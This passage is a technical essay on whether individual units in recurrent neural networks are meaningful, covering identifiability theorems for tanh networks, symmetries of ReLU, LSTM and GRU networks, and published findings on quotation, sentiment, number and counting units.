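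The rotated function also mixes coordinates, so it is not elementwise. Ordinary tanh sends a second coordinate of 1 to 0.762, whatever the first coordinate is. If we rotate, apply tanh and rotate back, $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0.861)$ but $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1.118, 0.257)$, so the second output coordinate depends on the first input coordinate.

The range of tanh limits which changes of basis can commute with it. Each unit's value lies between −1 and 1, so the states of a two-unit network lie in a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. A 45-degree rotation turns this square into a diamond. Exactly eight linear maps carry the square onto itself. Each keeps or swaps the two axes and reverses either, both or neither. Tanh commutes with all eight because it is the same function for every unit and $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. With $n$ units, the square becomes an $n$-dimensional cube, and there are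 $2^n n!$ such maps.

Tanh distinguishes the axes less when the values are small, because it is almost a straight line near zero. For $(0.2, 0)$, the direct result is 0.1974 and the rotated one 0.1987, a difference of less than 1%. Spreading a value over many units has the same effect, because each unit carries a small share of it. If we spread the 2 evenly over $n$ units, apply tanh and recombine the results, we get $\sqrt n\,\tanh(2/\sqrt n)$. This is 1.523 for four units and 1.974 for a hundred, which is close to 2. *Some additional SAE thoughts* describes the same effect for a feature spread over 100 neurons of a feedforward layer. The layer's response to the feature is close to linear, and the feature has to vary over a range $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as wide to recover the original nonlinearity. Lying along an axis therefore helps if the network has to threshold or saturate the feature,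 but not if it only has to store it.

### The theorems of Albertini and Sontag

These examples leave open whether some cleverer change to the weights could produce an equivalent tanh network with different units. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, prove that this is normally impossible. In the notation used here, their networks have the form

$$h_t = D h_{t-1} + g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

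where $D$ is a diagonal matrix and $g$ is an activation function that acts elementwise. Setting $D$ to zero and $g$ to tanh gives the plain recurrent network without a bias term.

Suppose two such networks share the same $g$, start from a hidden state of zero and give the same outputs for every input sequence. Under the theorem's conditions, given below, they have the same number of units, $n$, and a matrix $T$ relates all their weights as in the linear case. However, $T$ can now only reorder the units and reverse the signs of some of them. With $n!$ orders and $2^n$ patterns of signs, there are $2^n n!$ possible matrices. For 400 units that is about $10^{989}$, but each matrix only relabels the same units. Reversing a unit's sign reverses the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights, except for its weight onto itself, which is unchanged because it is both incoming and outgoing.

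The theorem has four conditions:

- The function $g$ is odd, meaning that $g(-x) = -g(x)$, and infinitely differentiable. Its slope at zero is not zero, infinitely many of its derivatives at zero are nonzero, and its slope approaches zero for large inputs. Tanh meets all of these requirements.
- No row of $W$ is zero, and no two rows are equal or opposite. Every unit therefore receives some input directly, and no two units receive the same input up to sign.
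- Every column of $C$ has a nonzero entry, so the readout uses every unit directly.
- With $g$ scaled to have slope 1 at zero, the columns of $W$, $(U+D)W$, $(U+D)^2W$ and so on together span the whole state space. Control theorists call this controllability.

The networks that violate the conditions on the weights are the solutions of a finite number of polynomial equations, so they form a set of measure zero. A network with weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore meets the conditions with probability 1.

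The two-unit state $(0.8A, 0.8A)$ from the first section shows what can go wrong otherwise. If two units have identical incoming weights, they always hold the same value, and the output depends only on the sum of their readout weights. Moving any amount of readout weight from one unit to the other leaves the output unchanged, so the network has infinitely many equivalents that are not relabellings.

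*Function Determines Form* contains the counterpart for continuous time, where units follow differential equations such as $\dot h = -h + g(Uh + Wx)$. The requirements on $g$ are weaker here: $g(0) = g''(0) = 0$, $g'(0) \neq 0$, and at least one higher derivative is nonzero at zero. If $g$ is not odd, sign reversals are also ruled out, leaving only reorderings of the units. Albertini and Sontag also show that a network's outputs essentially determine its activation function. They point out that the error function for fitting a network to data therefore has a finite set of global minima, whereas for a linear network a change of basis can always produce another minimum.

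In a third paper, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag prove the same result for arbitrary starting states, not just zero, in discrete and continuous time, for networks without the $D$ term. They require the network to be observable instead of requiring the readout to use every unit directly. A network is observable if, for any two different starting states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. For the networks they consider, this holds when every unit affects the output, directly or through other units, and no nonzero state is mapped to zero by both $U$ and $C$.

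The observability condition cannot be weakened further. If two different starting states of a network always lead to the same outputs, then starting the network from each of them gives two equivalent systems, and no reordering or sign reversal turns one into the other.

### Why a nonlinearity fixes the weights

Albertini and Sontag explain the idea with a single unit. Let an input $\mu$ enter the unit with weight $b$ and leave it with weight $c$, so that the output is $c\,g(b\mu)$. Suppose that another network, with weights $\tilde b$ and $\tilde c$, gives the same output for every $\mu$:

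$$c\,g(b\mu) = \tilde c\,g(\tilde b\mu)$$

Differentiate both sides once, and then three times, and set $\mu$ to zero. If the first and third derivatives of $g$ at zero are nonzero, as they are for tanh, this gives

$$cb = \tilde c\tilde b, \qquad cb^3 = \tilde c\tilde b^3$$

If $cb$ is not zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives $b^2 = \tilde b^2$, so the two networks have either the same weights or weights with both signs reversed.

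For a linear $g$, the third derivative is zero and only the first equation remains, so any two networks with the same product $cb$ are equivalent, such as one with $b = 1$, $c = 2$ and one with $b = 2$, $c = 1$. With tanh, these two networks give almost the same output for small inputs, but at $\mu = 1$ the first gives 1.523 and the second gives 0.964.

For discrete-time networks with several units, the proof starts with the output after one step from a zero hidden state, $C\,g(Wx_1)$. This output is a sum of the functions $g(w_i \cdot x_1)$ weighted by the readout, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. If no two rows are equal or opposite, these functions are linearly independent, so no combination of other units can reproduce one unit's contribution. Each unit must therefore have a matching unit in the equivalent network with the same input and readout weights, up to sign. This determines $T$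 without using the recurrent weights.

Albertini and Sontag then use longer sequences to determine the recurrent weights. They compare how strongly the later outputs of the two networks respond to a small change in the first input, which shows that $U$ and $T\tilde U T^{-1}$ have the same effect on every column of $W$, $(U+D)W$, $(U+D)^2W$ and so on. These columns span the state space by the controllability condition, so the two matrices are equal.

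### ReLU, LSTM and GRU

The theorems do not cover networks with the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, which is neither odd nor smooth, or the gated updates of the LSTM and the GRU. For all three, the derivations below work directly from the update rules. They show that certain changes are symmetries and rule out other linear changes of basis in the general case. Unlike the theorems, they do not prove that every pair of equivalent networks differs by one of these symmetries.

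For ReLU, we need matrices $T$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(Tv) = T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ for every $v$. Setting $v$ to the basis vector $e_j$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(Te_j) = Te_j$, so no entry of $T$ can be negative. Now set $v = e_j - s\,e_k$ for some positive number $s$. ReLU removes the negative part, so row $i$ requires

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(T_{ij} - s\,T_{ik}) = T_{ij}$$

If $T_{ij}$ and $T_{ik}$ were both positive, the left side would be smaller than the right. So each row of $T$ has at most one nonzero entry, and because $T$ is invertible, each row and column has exactly one. The allowed changes are reorderings combined with positive rescalings. To make unit $j$ ten times larger, one multiplies its bias and incoming weights by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. Its weight onto itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it does not change.

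The scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary, although its axis is not. A unit whose values reach 50 is not necessarily more important than one whose values reach 0.5. A fair comparison between units and random directions has to put the units on a common scale first, because otherwise a random weighting mostly reflects the units with the largest values.

ReLU also has an exception that the matrix argument misses. If the inputs are bounded and a group of units always stays above zero, ReLU leaves those units unchanged and they form a linear network. One can then replace them with any invertible linear mixture of themselves, adding constants large enough to keep the new values positive and adjusting the biases to compensate. Whether the axes of a ReLU network are special therefore depends on whether its units ever output zero.

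The gates of an LSTM prevent its cell state from being rewritten in an arbitrary basis, as the state of a linear network can be, even though the cell state's update is linear in its old value for given gate values. A change of basis $T$ turns the forget gate into $T^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(f_t)\,T$, where $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$ is the diagonal matrix of gate values. The new network can implement this with its own gates only if the matrix is still diagonal, so the columns of $T$ must be eigenvectors of $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$. If all the gate values differ, those eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, and the only changes left are reordering and rescaling the coordinates. The two tanh functions in the LSTM exclude every scale factor except 1 and −1.

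To flip the sign of cell $j$, one negates row $j$ of $W_c$ and $U_c$, along with the candidate's bias if it has one. This flips the sign of the candidate, and therefore of the cell value $c^j$ and the hidden value $h^j$. To compensate, one then negates the peephole weights attached to cell $j$, column $j$ of all four $U$ matrices, and column $j$ of the readout. The gates keep their values. Their signs could not be flipped this way because the logistic function satisfies $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$ and so is not odd.

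Reordering an LSTM's cells leaves its function unchanged only if cell $j$, hidden unit $j$ and their gates move together. An LSTM with $n$ cells therefore has $2^n n!$ symmetries of this kind, counting sign flips as well as reorderings.

In the GRU, the update gate plays the role of the forget gate, and the tanh in the candidate fixes the scale. Flipping the sign of unit $j$ requires negating row $j$ of $W$ and $U$, then column $j$ of $U$, $U_z$, $U_r$ and the readout. This works for both variants of the reset gate and again gives $2^n n!$ symmetries, counting reorderings of the units. In both gated architectures, multiplication by the gates helps make the axes special, as does tanh.

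### An exchange on LessWrong

Similar questions came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Kaj Sotala's *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* (2015). One commenter doubted that neural networks learn natural representations of the world and cited Szegedy and colleagues, among others. Another, Vika, replied by pointing to the recurrent networks that keep track of quotation marks and brackets.

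The sceptic replied with four tests that a natural representation should pass. Three concerned performance on other data from the same domain, transfer to new domains, and robustness to imperceptible changes in an image. The fourth, which the sceptic called "canonicality", required performance to fall if a random invertible linear transformation of the learned features replaced them. The sceptic reasoned that if a single unit is meaningful, a random mixture of cats, dogs and a hundred other things cannot be equally meaningful. They thought that neural networks fail this test almost by their nature.

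According to one reply, changing the basis of the values that go into a nonlinearity would destroy performance, while changing the basis of the values that come out would make them look meaningless but leave the algorithm working. In a recurrent network, this second change means storing $Mh_t$ instead of $h_t$, for some invertible matrix $M$, and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ before every later use. The network's outputs stay the same, but its update becomes $M\tanh(\dots)$, so it is no longer a plain recurrent network. The theorems show that the axes are special among the coordinate systems in which the network keeps its elementwise form, so they do not rule out this change.

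The sceptic then narrowed the objection, arguing that reading meaning into single units relies on "a sort of delicate symmetry-breaking" that could come only from the training procedure or noise in the data, not from the model itself. The reply was that pointwise nonlinearities, which act on each unit separately, "introduce a preferred basis" and make single units much more meaningful than linear combinations of them. The sceptic agreed but still wanted an explanation of why the preferred basis "ends up being as meaningful as it does", calling this a much more minor objection.

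The sceptic was right to concede the point about where the symmetry-breaking comes from, because theorems that Albertini and Sontag proved in the early 1990s rule out the original claim for tanh networks. But whether the nonlinearities make the units meaningful still matters. The reply combined this claim with the claim that nonlinearities single out the units, and only the latter follows from the symmetries.

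### A privileged basis and aligned features

The axes that an architecture singles out form its privileged basis. A contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion *coordinate free interpretability theory* says the usual reason to expect one is the use of activation functions such as ReLU. The initial weights do not normally provide one, because researchers usually draw them from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction. The data may have special axes, but the contributor expects the first linear layer to remove them.

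Elhage and colleagues distinguish whether a privileged basis exists from whether features align with it. A privileged basis makes the second question meaningful and somewhat encourages features to align with individual units. Superposition works against this alignment because it forces features to share units.

The incentive can be weak, as in a two-unit tanh network that has to store two binary features, $A$ and $B$. With one unit per feature, the network can produce the state $(0.8A, 0.8B)$ exactly. Suppose it instead uses the sum-and-difference code from the first section, with incoming weights that give $(0.4, 0.4)$ for $A$ alone and $(0.4, -0.4)$ for $B$ alone. When both features are present, an exact code would give $(0.8, 0)$, but tanh reduces this to $(0.69, 0)$. The sum of the two units, which should indicate $A$, is therefore 0.8 when $A$ is present alone and 0.69 when $B$ is present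 too.

The 14% discrepancy is a real drawback of mixing, but a threshold at 0.4 still reads $A$ without error. The network can also shrink the discrepancy to less than 0.2% by dividing the stored values by ten and multiplying the readout weights by ten. With noise, larger values would work better, which would increase the advantage of aligning features with units. The architecture alone does not determine which of the two codes a network will learn, and only measurements on trained networks can show how often features and units line up.

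### What unique weights leave open

Units can be unique without being understandable. For example, a tanh network with random weights meets the conditions on the weights with probability 1, so its units are unique up to order and sign, although it has learned nothing. It would also pass one form of the canonicality test, since rotating the values that enter its tanh would change what it computes. Yet its units can still respond to mixtures of inputs too complicated for anyone to describe.

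The theorems also require exactly equal outputs for all inputs, so they do not cover networks that are nearly equivalent. Suppose we take a linear network and a copy of it in a rotated basis, and in both we divide the input weights by 100, multiply the readout weights by 100, and insert a tanh into the update. For moderate inputs, the hidden values are then so small that tanh is almost linear. Over a limited number of steps, the two networks' outputs are almost identical, even though the units of one are mixtures of the units of the other. Making the hidden values another ten times smaller would reduce the difference about a hundredfold. The outputs never match exactly, so this does not contradict the theorems, but no practical test of behaviour would give a reason to prefer one set of units. The case for treating a tanh network's axes as special is strong only if its units regularly reach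 the range where tanh is clearly nonlinear.

Another reason the theorems don't cover language networks is that the proofs vary the inputs continuously, and the one-unit argument takes derivatives with respect to the input. A network that reads text receives one of a finite set of vectors at each step, one for each character or word. Two such networks could in principle agree on every possible text and differ on inputs that never occur. Most trained networks also have bias terms, which the three papers leave out. Albertini and Sontag mention an earlier result by Héctor Sussmann that allows biases, but it covers only feedforward tanh networks with a single hidden layer.

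Two networks trained separately on the same task will almost never be exact equivalents, so the theorems give no reason to expect their units to match. *Features of SAEs are universal*, by an independent researcher, compares nine copies of a small transformer language model, each trained from a different random starting point. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many rarely active features. The copies learned the same features, but the features' directions matched only up to a random rotation. This shows that networks can share features but store them along different axes, though the experiment did not test recurrent networks.

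## Single units that track something nameable in language networks

Between 2015 and 2019, four groups of researchers found units in trained LSTMs that track quotation marks, the sentiment of a review, the grammatical number of a subject, and a running count. Most of their evidence concerns the cell state, which the network updates elementwise.

### Quotation marks, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in either Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). The best LSTMs had two or three layers and about 1.3 million weights. To see what a cell was doing, the researchers coloured each character of a text by that cell's value of $\tanh(c)$.

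One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if" in the code. Another cell's value rose with indentation depth.

An LSTM could track quotations with a cell that holds +1 inside quotation marks and −1 outside, assuming the same character opens and closes a quotation. On every other character, the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value stays the same. On a quotation mark, the gates reverse, and a strong negative weight from the unit onto its own candidate makes the new value the opposite of the old one. Karpathy and colleagues call writing down such weights a simple exercise, and wanted to know whether training on real text would produce them. They had some reason to doubt it, because their training procedure carried error signals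 back through at most 100 characters. The quotation cell in their trained network nevertheless stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters.

These cells pass the tracking test on the published passages, and the long quotation is good evidence of persistence. But the researchers did not intervene on any cell, and the networks' predictions show only that the information is somewhere in the state. For example, line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. It must therefore keep track of the distance from the last break, but it may also use cells other than the one shown.

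The paper does not report what share of cells are interpretable. Karpathy informally estimated about 5%, and he could not interpret many of the others. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Du, Liu and Hu (2018), similarly describes the result as showing that a few dimensions follow specific structures and most are hard to interpret.

### Selection bias in displayed examples

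When a researcher looks through many cells, some will match a feature by accident. Suppose a passage alternates between five stretches inside quotation marks and five outside, and a cell is high or low in each stretch at random. The chance that it matches the quotations perfectly, by being either high inside all of them and low outside or the reverse, is $2/2^{10}$, or 1 in 512. Among 1,000 such cells, about two would look like quotation detectors. A researcher who checked for ten different features, each with its own pattern, would find about twenty matching cells.

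Testing on a second passage of the same length would rule out nearly all the accidental matches, since each has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching again with the same sign. Karpathy and colleagues do not report such a test. Their quotation cell is less likely to be an accident than the example suggests, because it switches at the right characters and not merely in the right stretches. However, we could not infer anything about the other cells from a handful of genuine examples.

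### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a much larger network, a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In this LSTM variant, the recurrent weights depend on the current input. They trained it for about a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran the network over labelled reviews and trained a linear classifier on the cell state at the end of each one. One unit contributed noticeably more to the classifier than the others.

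A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews in the test set, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains. Selection bias cannot explain the result, because a lucky choice among 4,096 units would not reach 92% on test reviews. Selection bias does affect the paper's heat maps, which show six reviews drawn at random from 100 with especially high contrast.

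The unit passes the tracking test and largely passes the persistence test, since the same threshold works for reviews of different lengths. For the intervention test, the researchers fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. Setting it to +1 produced positive reviews and setting it to −1 produced negative ones, although some of the negative reviews included positive sentences. The researchers suggest this may reflect the training data, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published samples but did not measure how often the intervention worked.

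In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the original network's weights and trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on four sets of reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
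|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy rises slightly on the Stanford set. Most of the sentiment information is therefore not confined to that unit. Radford and colleagues made their comparison on the dataset where the unit does best. On the three sets of shorter reviews, the unit alone is about three points less accurate than the full state.

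Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random draws of 100 units, using the Stanford set. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit. A random draw includes that unit only 2.4% of the time, so the information must be spread across many units. But each classifier uses the best weighted combination of its 100 units, so this result does not show that a typical unit is as good as the sentiment unit.

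Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs but left it in the running network, so their deletion experiment was not an ablation. While the network read each review, the unit still fed into the gates and candidates of every other unit, so the others may carry copies of its value. Testing this would require holding the unit at zero throughout the review and then checking whether the rest of the state still predicts sentiment. Their result shows that other units also carry sentiment information at the end of a review. It doesn't contradict the finding that changing the sentiment unit changes what the network writes.

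They also found a reason to describe the feature more narrowly. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford review cut the accuracy of the full-state classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%, and "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. One word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten words cut accuracy to between 50% and 53%. The state at the end of a text depends heavily on the last few words. This experiment used all the units, so it does not isolate the sentiment unit, but Radford and colleagues describe that unit as an estimate of local sentiment. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, also reports weaker results on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

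The unit seems to be reproducible. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new copy of the network, they again found one strongly predictive unit. Its sign was the opposite of the original's, as in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia, but this is not a real difference because sign flips are a symmetry of the LSTM.

Later research on transformers shifted from single units to directions in activation space. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment information across a range of models, and that intervening along it changes their behaviour. This supports the idea that language models store sentiment in a simple form, though not necessarily in a single unit.

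### Number units

The most thorough study of single units in a recurrent language network is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which examines how an existing LSTM keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", for example, the verb must agree with "boys" and not with the nearer noun, "car". The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

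They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Zeroing only two of the units consistently brought performance close to chance in the difficult sentences, where a noun of the other number stands between subject and verb. Zeroing unit 776 had this effect only for plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 only for singular ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where zeroing the unit lowered it by less than 10%.

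| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

When a singular subject appears, unit 988 opens its input gate and stores a negative value. Its forget gate then stays near 1 and its input gate near 0 until the verb, so a second noun before the verb cannot overwrite the stored value. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Both units' readout weights form separate groups for singular and plural verbs, and their signs favour the correct verb form.

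To test persistence, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on activity at the subject and applied it, unchanged, to every later word. The classifier remained accurate throughout when it used the two long-range number units. When it used the rest of the network, it worked for a few words and then became systematically wrong at the second noun, because the other units had switched to the number of the most recent noun, which in these sentences is the opposite of the subject's. Ten of these short-range units had readout weights similar to those of the two long-range units. Ablating all ten hurt performance on easy sentences more than ablating ten random units did, which explains why ablating any single unit did not affect "the boys greet".

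The researchers then looked for what controls the gates of units 776 and 988. They trained a regression to predict, from the hidden state, how many grammatical phrases are open at each word, and selected the units with the largest weights. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, stayed positive from the subject to its verb, even when another verb came in between, and dropped right afterwards. Its weights onto the forget gates of the two number units were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the mean of all incoming weights, and its weights onto their input gates were 16 and 7 standard deviations below the mean. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore makes the number units keep their contents and ignore new input.

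The connections from unit 1150 to the number units belong to the recurrent matrices, so they are mixing in the sense used here. They protect the stored number from being overwritten rather than scrambling it, which counts against the argument that mixing destroys the meaning of units. Without mixing, a number unit could respond only to the current word and its own past value, without access to unit 1150's record of the sentence structure.

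The two number units pass the tracking and persistence tests, and they pass the intervention test by ablation. Lakretz and colleagues did not test whether setting a number unit to its value for the opposite number changed the verb. The evidence for unit 1150 is slightly weaker. Ablating the syntax units as a group significantly reduced performance on most of the sentences with an intervening noun, but the evidence for unit 1150's particular role comes from its activity and weights. The other syntax units had no easily interpretable dynamics.

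The main findings held across different random starting weights and training settings. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), builds on the same units to study sentences with one dependency inside another. Such sentences are naturally difficult for this mechanism because a single cell can hold the grammatical number of only one subject at a time.

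### Counting units

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav predicted from the update rules which architectures would develop counting units. An LSTM can set both its forget and input gates to 1, which gives $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde c_t$. If the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is +1 for one symbol and −1 for another, the cell counts the difference between them. A GRU cannot do this, because a single gate controls both how much it keeps and how much it writes, so writing more means keeping less, and its values always stay between −1 and 1. It would need steps of at most 0.02 to count to 100 in that range, which means holding its gates at precise intermediate values.

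One study trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise strings of the form $a^n b^n$ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's) and $a^n b^n c^n$. The training strings went up to $n = 100$ for the first language and $n = 50$ for the second. On random test strings, the LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the first language and 98.6% on the second, while the GRUs reached 87.0% and 86.9%. In plots of the cell states, the LSTM trained on $a^n b^n$ has one cell that rises with each a and falls with each b, and the LSTM trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ has two counting cells. The GRUs had no clear counting units.

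The LSTM's counter is slightly inaccurate because its gates never quite reach 0 or 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After $n$ of each, the remainder is $0.01n$, which by $n = 98$ amounts to one extra b. The trained network made this type of error. It was correct up to $n = 256$, then began to accept $a^n b^{n+1}$ instead of $a^n b^n$. The match between the cell's drift and the output errors suggests that the network uses the cell, just as matching errors would for a quotation unit. The counting units pass the tracking test and, apart from the drift, the persistence test, but the researchers did not run the intervention test by ablating or changing any cells.

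In the linear bracket-counting network of Foerster and colleagues, the counts became readable only after a change of basis, whereas in these LSTMs they were visible in single cells. The networks differ in task and size, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result is what one would expect if gates encourage counts to align with single cells.

Later theoretical work confirms the result for GRUs but conflicts with it for plain ReLU networks. Weiss and colleagues argue that plain ReLU networks can count with two units, one for increases and one for decreases. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that at finite precision both GRUs and single-layer ReLU networks are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, which cannot count without limit. The disagreement seems to depend on what "finite precision" allows. Any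 network with a fixed number of bits, including an LSTM, has finitely many states and so cannot count forever. In practice, how far a trained network counts before it fails matters more. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) repeats the distinction between LSTMs, which count, and GRUs, which seem not to.

### Units with no clear reading

In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) examined whole networks and found little order in single units. They measured each word's average effect on each unit and found that almost every word changes almost every unit, and that each unit may respond strongly to many words. They call the information "highly distributed".

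Ming and colleagues' finding rules out a simple code with one word per unit, but units could still track more abstract features. A sentiment unit, for example, should respond to "great", "awful" and hundreds of other words, because they all carry sentiment. The measure also captures changes in a unit's value, not the value it holds, so a number unit that holds its value across five words would barely register during that time.

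Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*, trained a 50-unit LSTM on games of Rock-Paper-Scissors between people and a computer program. The program played at one of three levels. At level 0 it chose moves with fixed probabilities, at level 1 it chose the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it chose the best response to a level-1 player. The LSTM predicted the program's next move with 92% accuracy, excluding rounds in which the program moved at random. After a few rounds, a small classifier identified the program's level from the hidden state in over 99% of test cases, but Stepanik saw "no obvious order" when examining the 50 units one by one.

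Stepanik concludes that a combination of units, possibly a nonlinear one, encodes the level. The experiment is a clear case of information that is easy to extract from the whole state but not visible in individual units. However, he only inspected the activations by eye and did not train a classifier on each unit, so some units might still pass a quantitative test. Each round also had its own classifier with a hidden layer, so the high accuracy does not show that the level has a stable code or that a fixed direction would capture it.

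*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) also observes that most units have no clear interpretation, so it analyses the hidden state as a whole.

### Whether selective units matter more

Even if a unit has a clear reading, it may be no more important to the network than the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers. For each unit, they compared its mean activity for the class that excites it most, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean activity for all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

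$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The researchers set each unit to zero and measured the damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so setting the more selective units to zero did less damage. The researchers also found no sign that selective units matter more in a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They warn that studying networks through their most selective units may mislead.

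None of these networks was recurrent, and Morcos and colleagues add that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features in general. Their index assumes that activity is never negative, as with ReLU, so it cannot be applied directly to tanh units. If a sentiment unit averaged 0.6 on positive reviews and −0.6 on negative ones, the denominator of the index would be zero.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that redundancy between units can also make single ablations misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 replication that found the same result for single ablations, but removing many units together made selectivity appear mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers class selectivity. They found that image networks did not need selective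 units to perform well, and sometimes did better with less selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity does matter for learning during the first epochs.

Lakretz and colleagues' results show that a selective unit in a recurrent language network can matter far more than the rest, and why an average over units or tasks could miss it. Ablating either long-range unit has almost no effect on easy sentences, where the short-range units also store the subject's grammatical number. On a collection of natural sentences, ablating the plural unit still reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect. The researchers could identify both units only because they had built sentences in which the network has to remember the subject's number past a noun of the opposite number.

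### The missing comparison with random directions

No published study appears to compare the units of a recurrent language network with randomly rotated directions, although a suitable method exists for image networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched single units in a 256-unit layer, then applied random rotations to the layer's activations and counted again. The count fell in this network, whereas it should have stayed about the same if units were no more meaningful than other directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had concluded from their own comparison.

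For the sentiment unit, a calculation gives part of the answer. Rescale all units to the same variance, and let $r_j$ be the correlation of unit $j$ with sentiment. Provided that a few shared patterns do not dominate the state, the squared correlation of a random direction with sentiment is on average about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j^2$$

A random direction therefore does about as well as a typical unit. On a balanced set of reviews, 92.3% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between prediction and label. Donnelly and Roegiest found many units that predict sentiment poorly on their own, so the sentiment unit should do much better than a typical random direction. A fairer comparison is with the best of 4,096 random directions, which would have nearly four times the correlation of a typical one. It could come close to the sentiment unit only if typical units had a correlation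 of roughly 0.2 or more. Donnelly and Roegiest could have checked this, because they measured the accuracy of every unit separately, but they did not make the comparison.

The case for the number units is stronger, because a random rotation would almost certainly not produce another direction with the same effect as unit 776. Setting that unit to zero reduces accuracy to chance. In a randomly rotated basis of 650 directions, each direction would typically contain about 1/650 of the squared length of unit 776's axis, and the best would contain about 2%, so setting one of them to zero would leave the stored number almost intact.

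Putting the cells on a common scale is essential for counting units, because a counter may reach 100 while the other nine cells stay near zero, and almost any weighted combination of the raw values will then follow the count. Karpathy and colleagues did not publish a number for how closely any cell follows its feature, so this calculation is not possible for the quotation and line-length cells.

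## Two recurrent networks analysed unit by unit

Researchers studying language networks mostly worked from the activity of units, and Lakretz and colleagues went furthest in following a feature through the recurrent weights. In two later projects, researchers tried to explain networks more fully from their weights. In the first, they labelled most of the units in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In the second, they made some progress but did not fully explain a network with only 432 parameters.

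### A network that plays Sokoban

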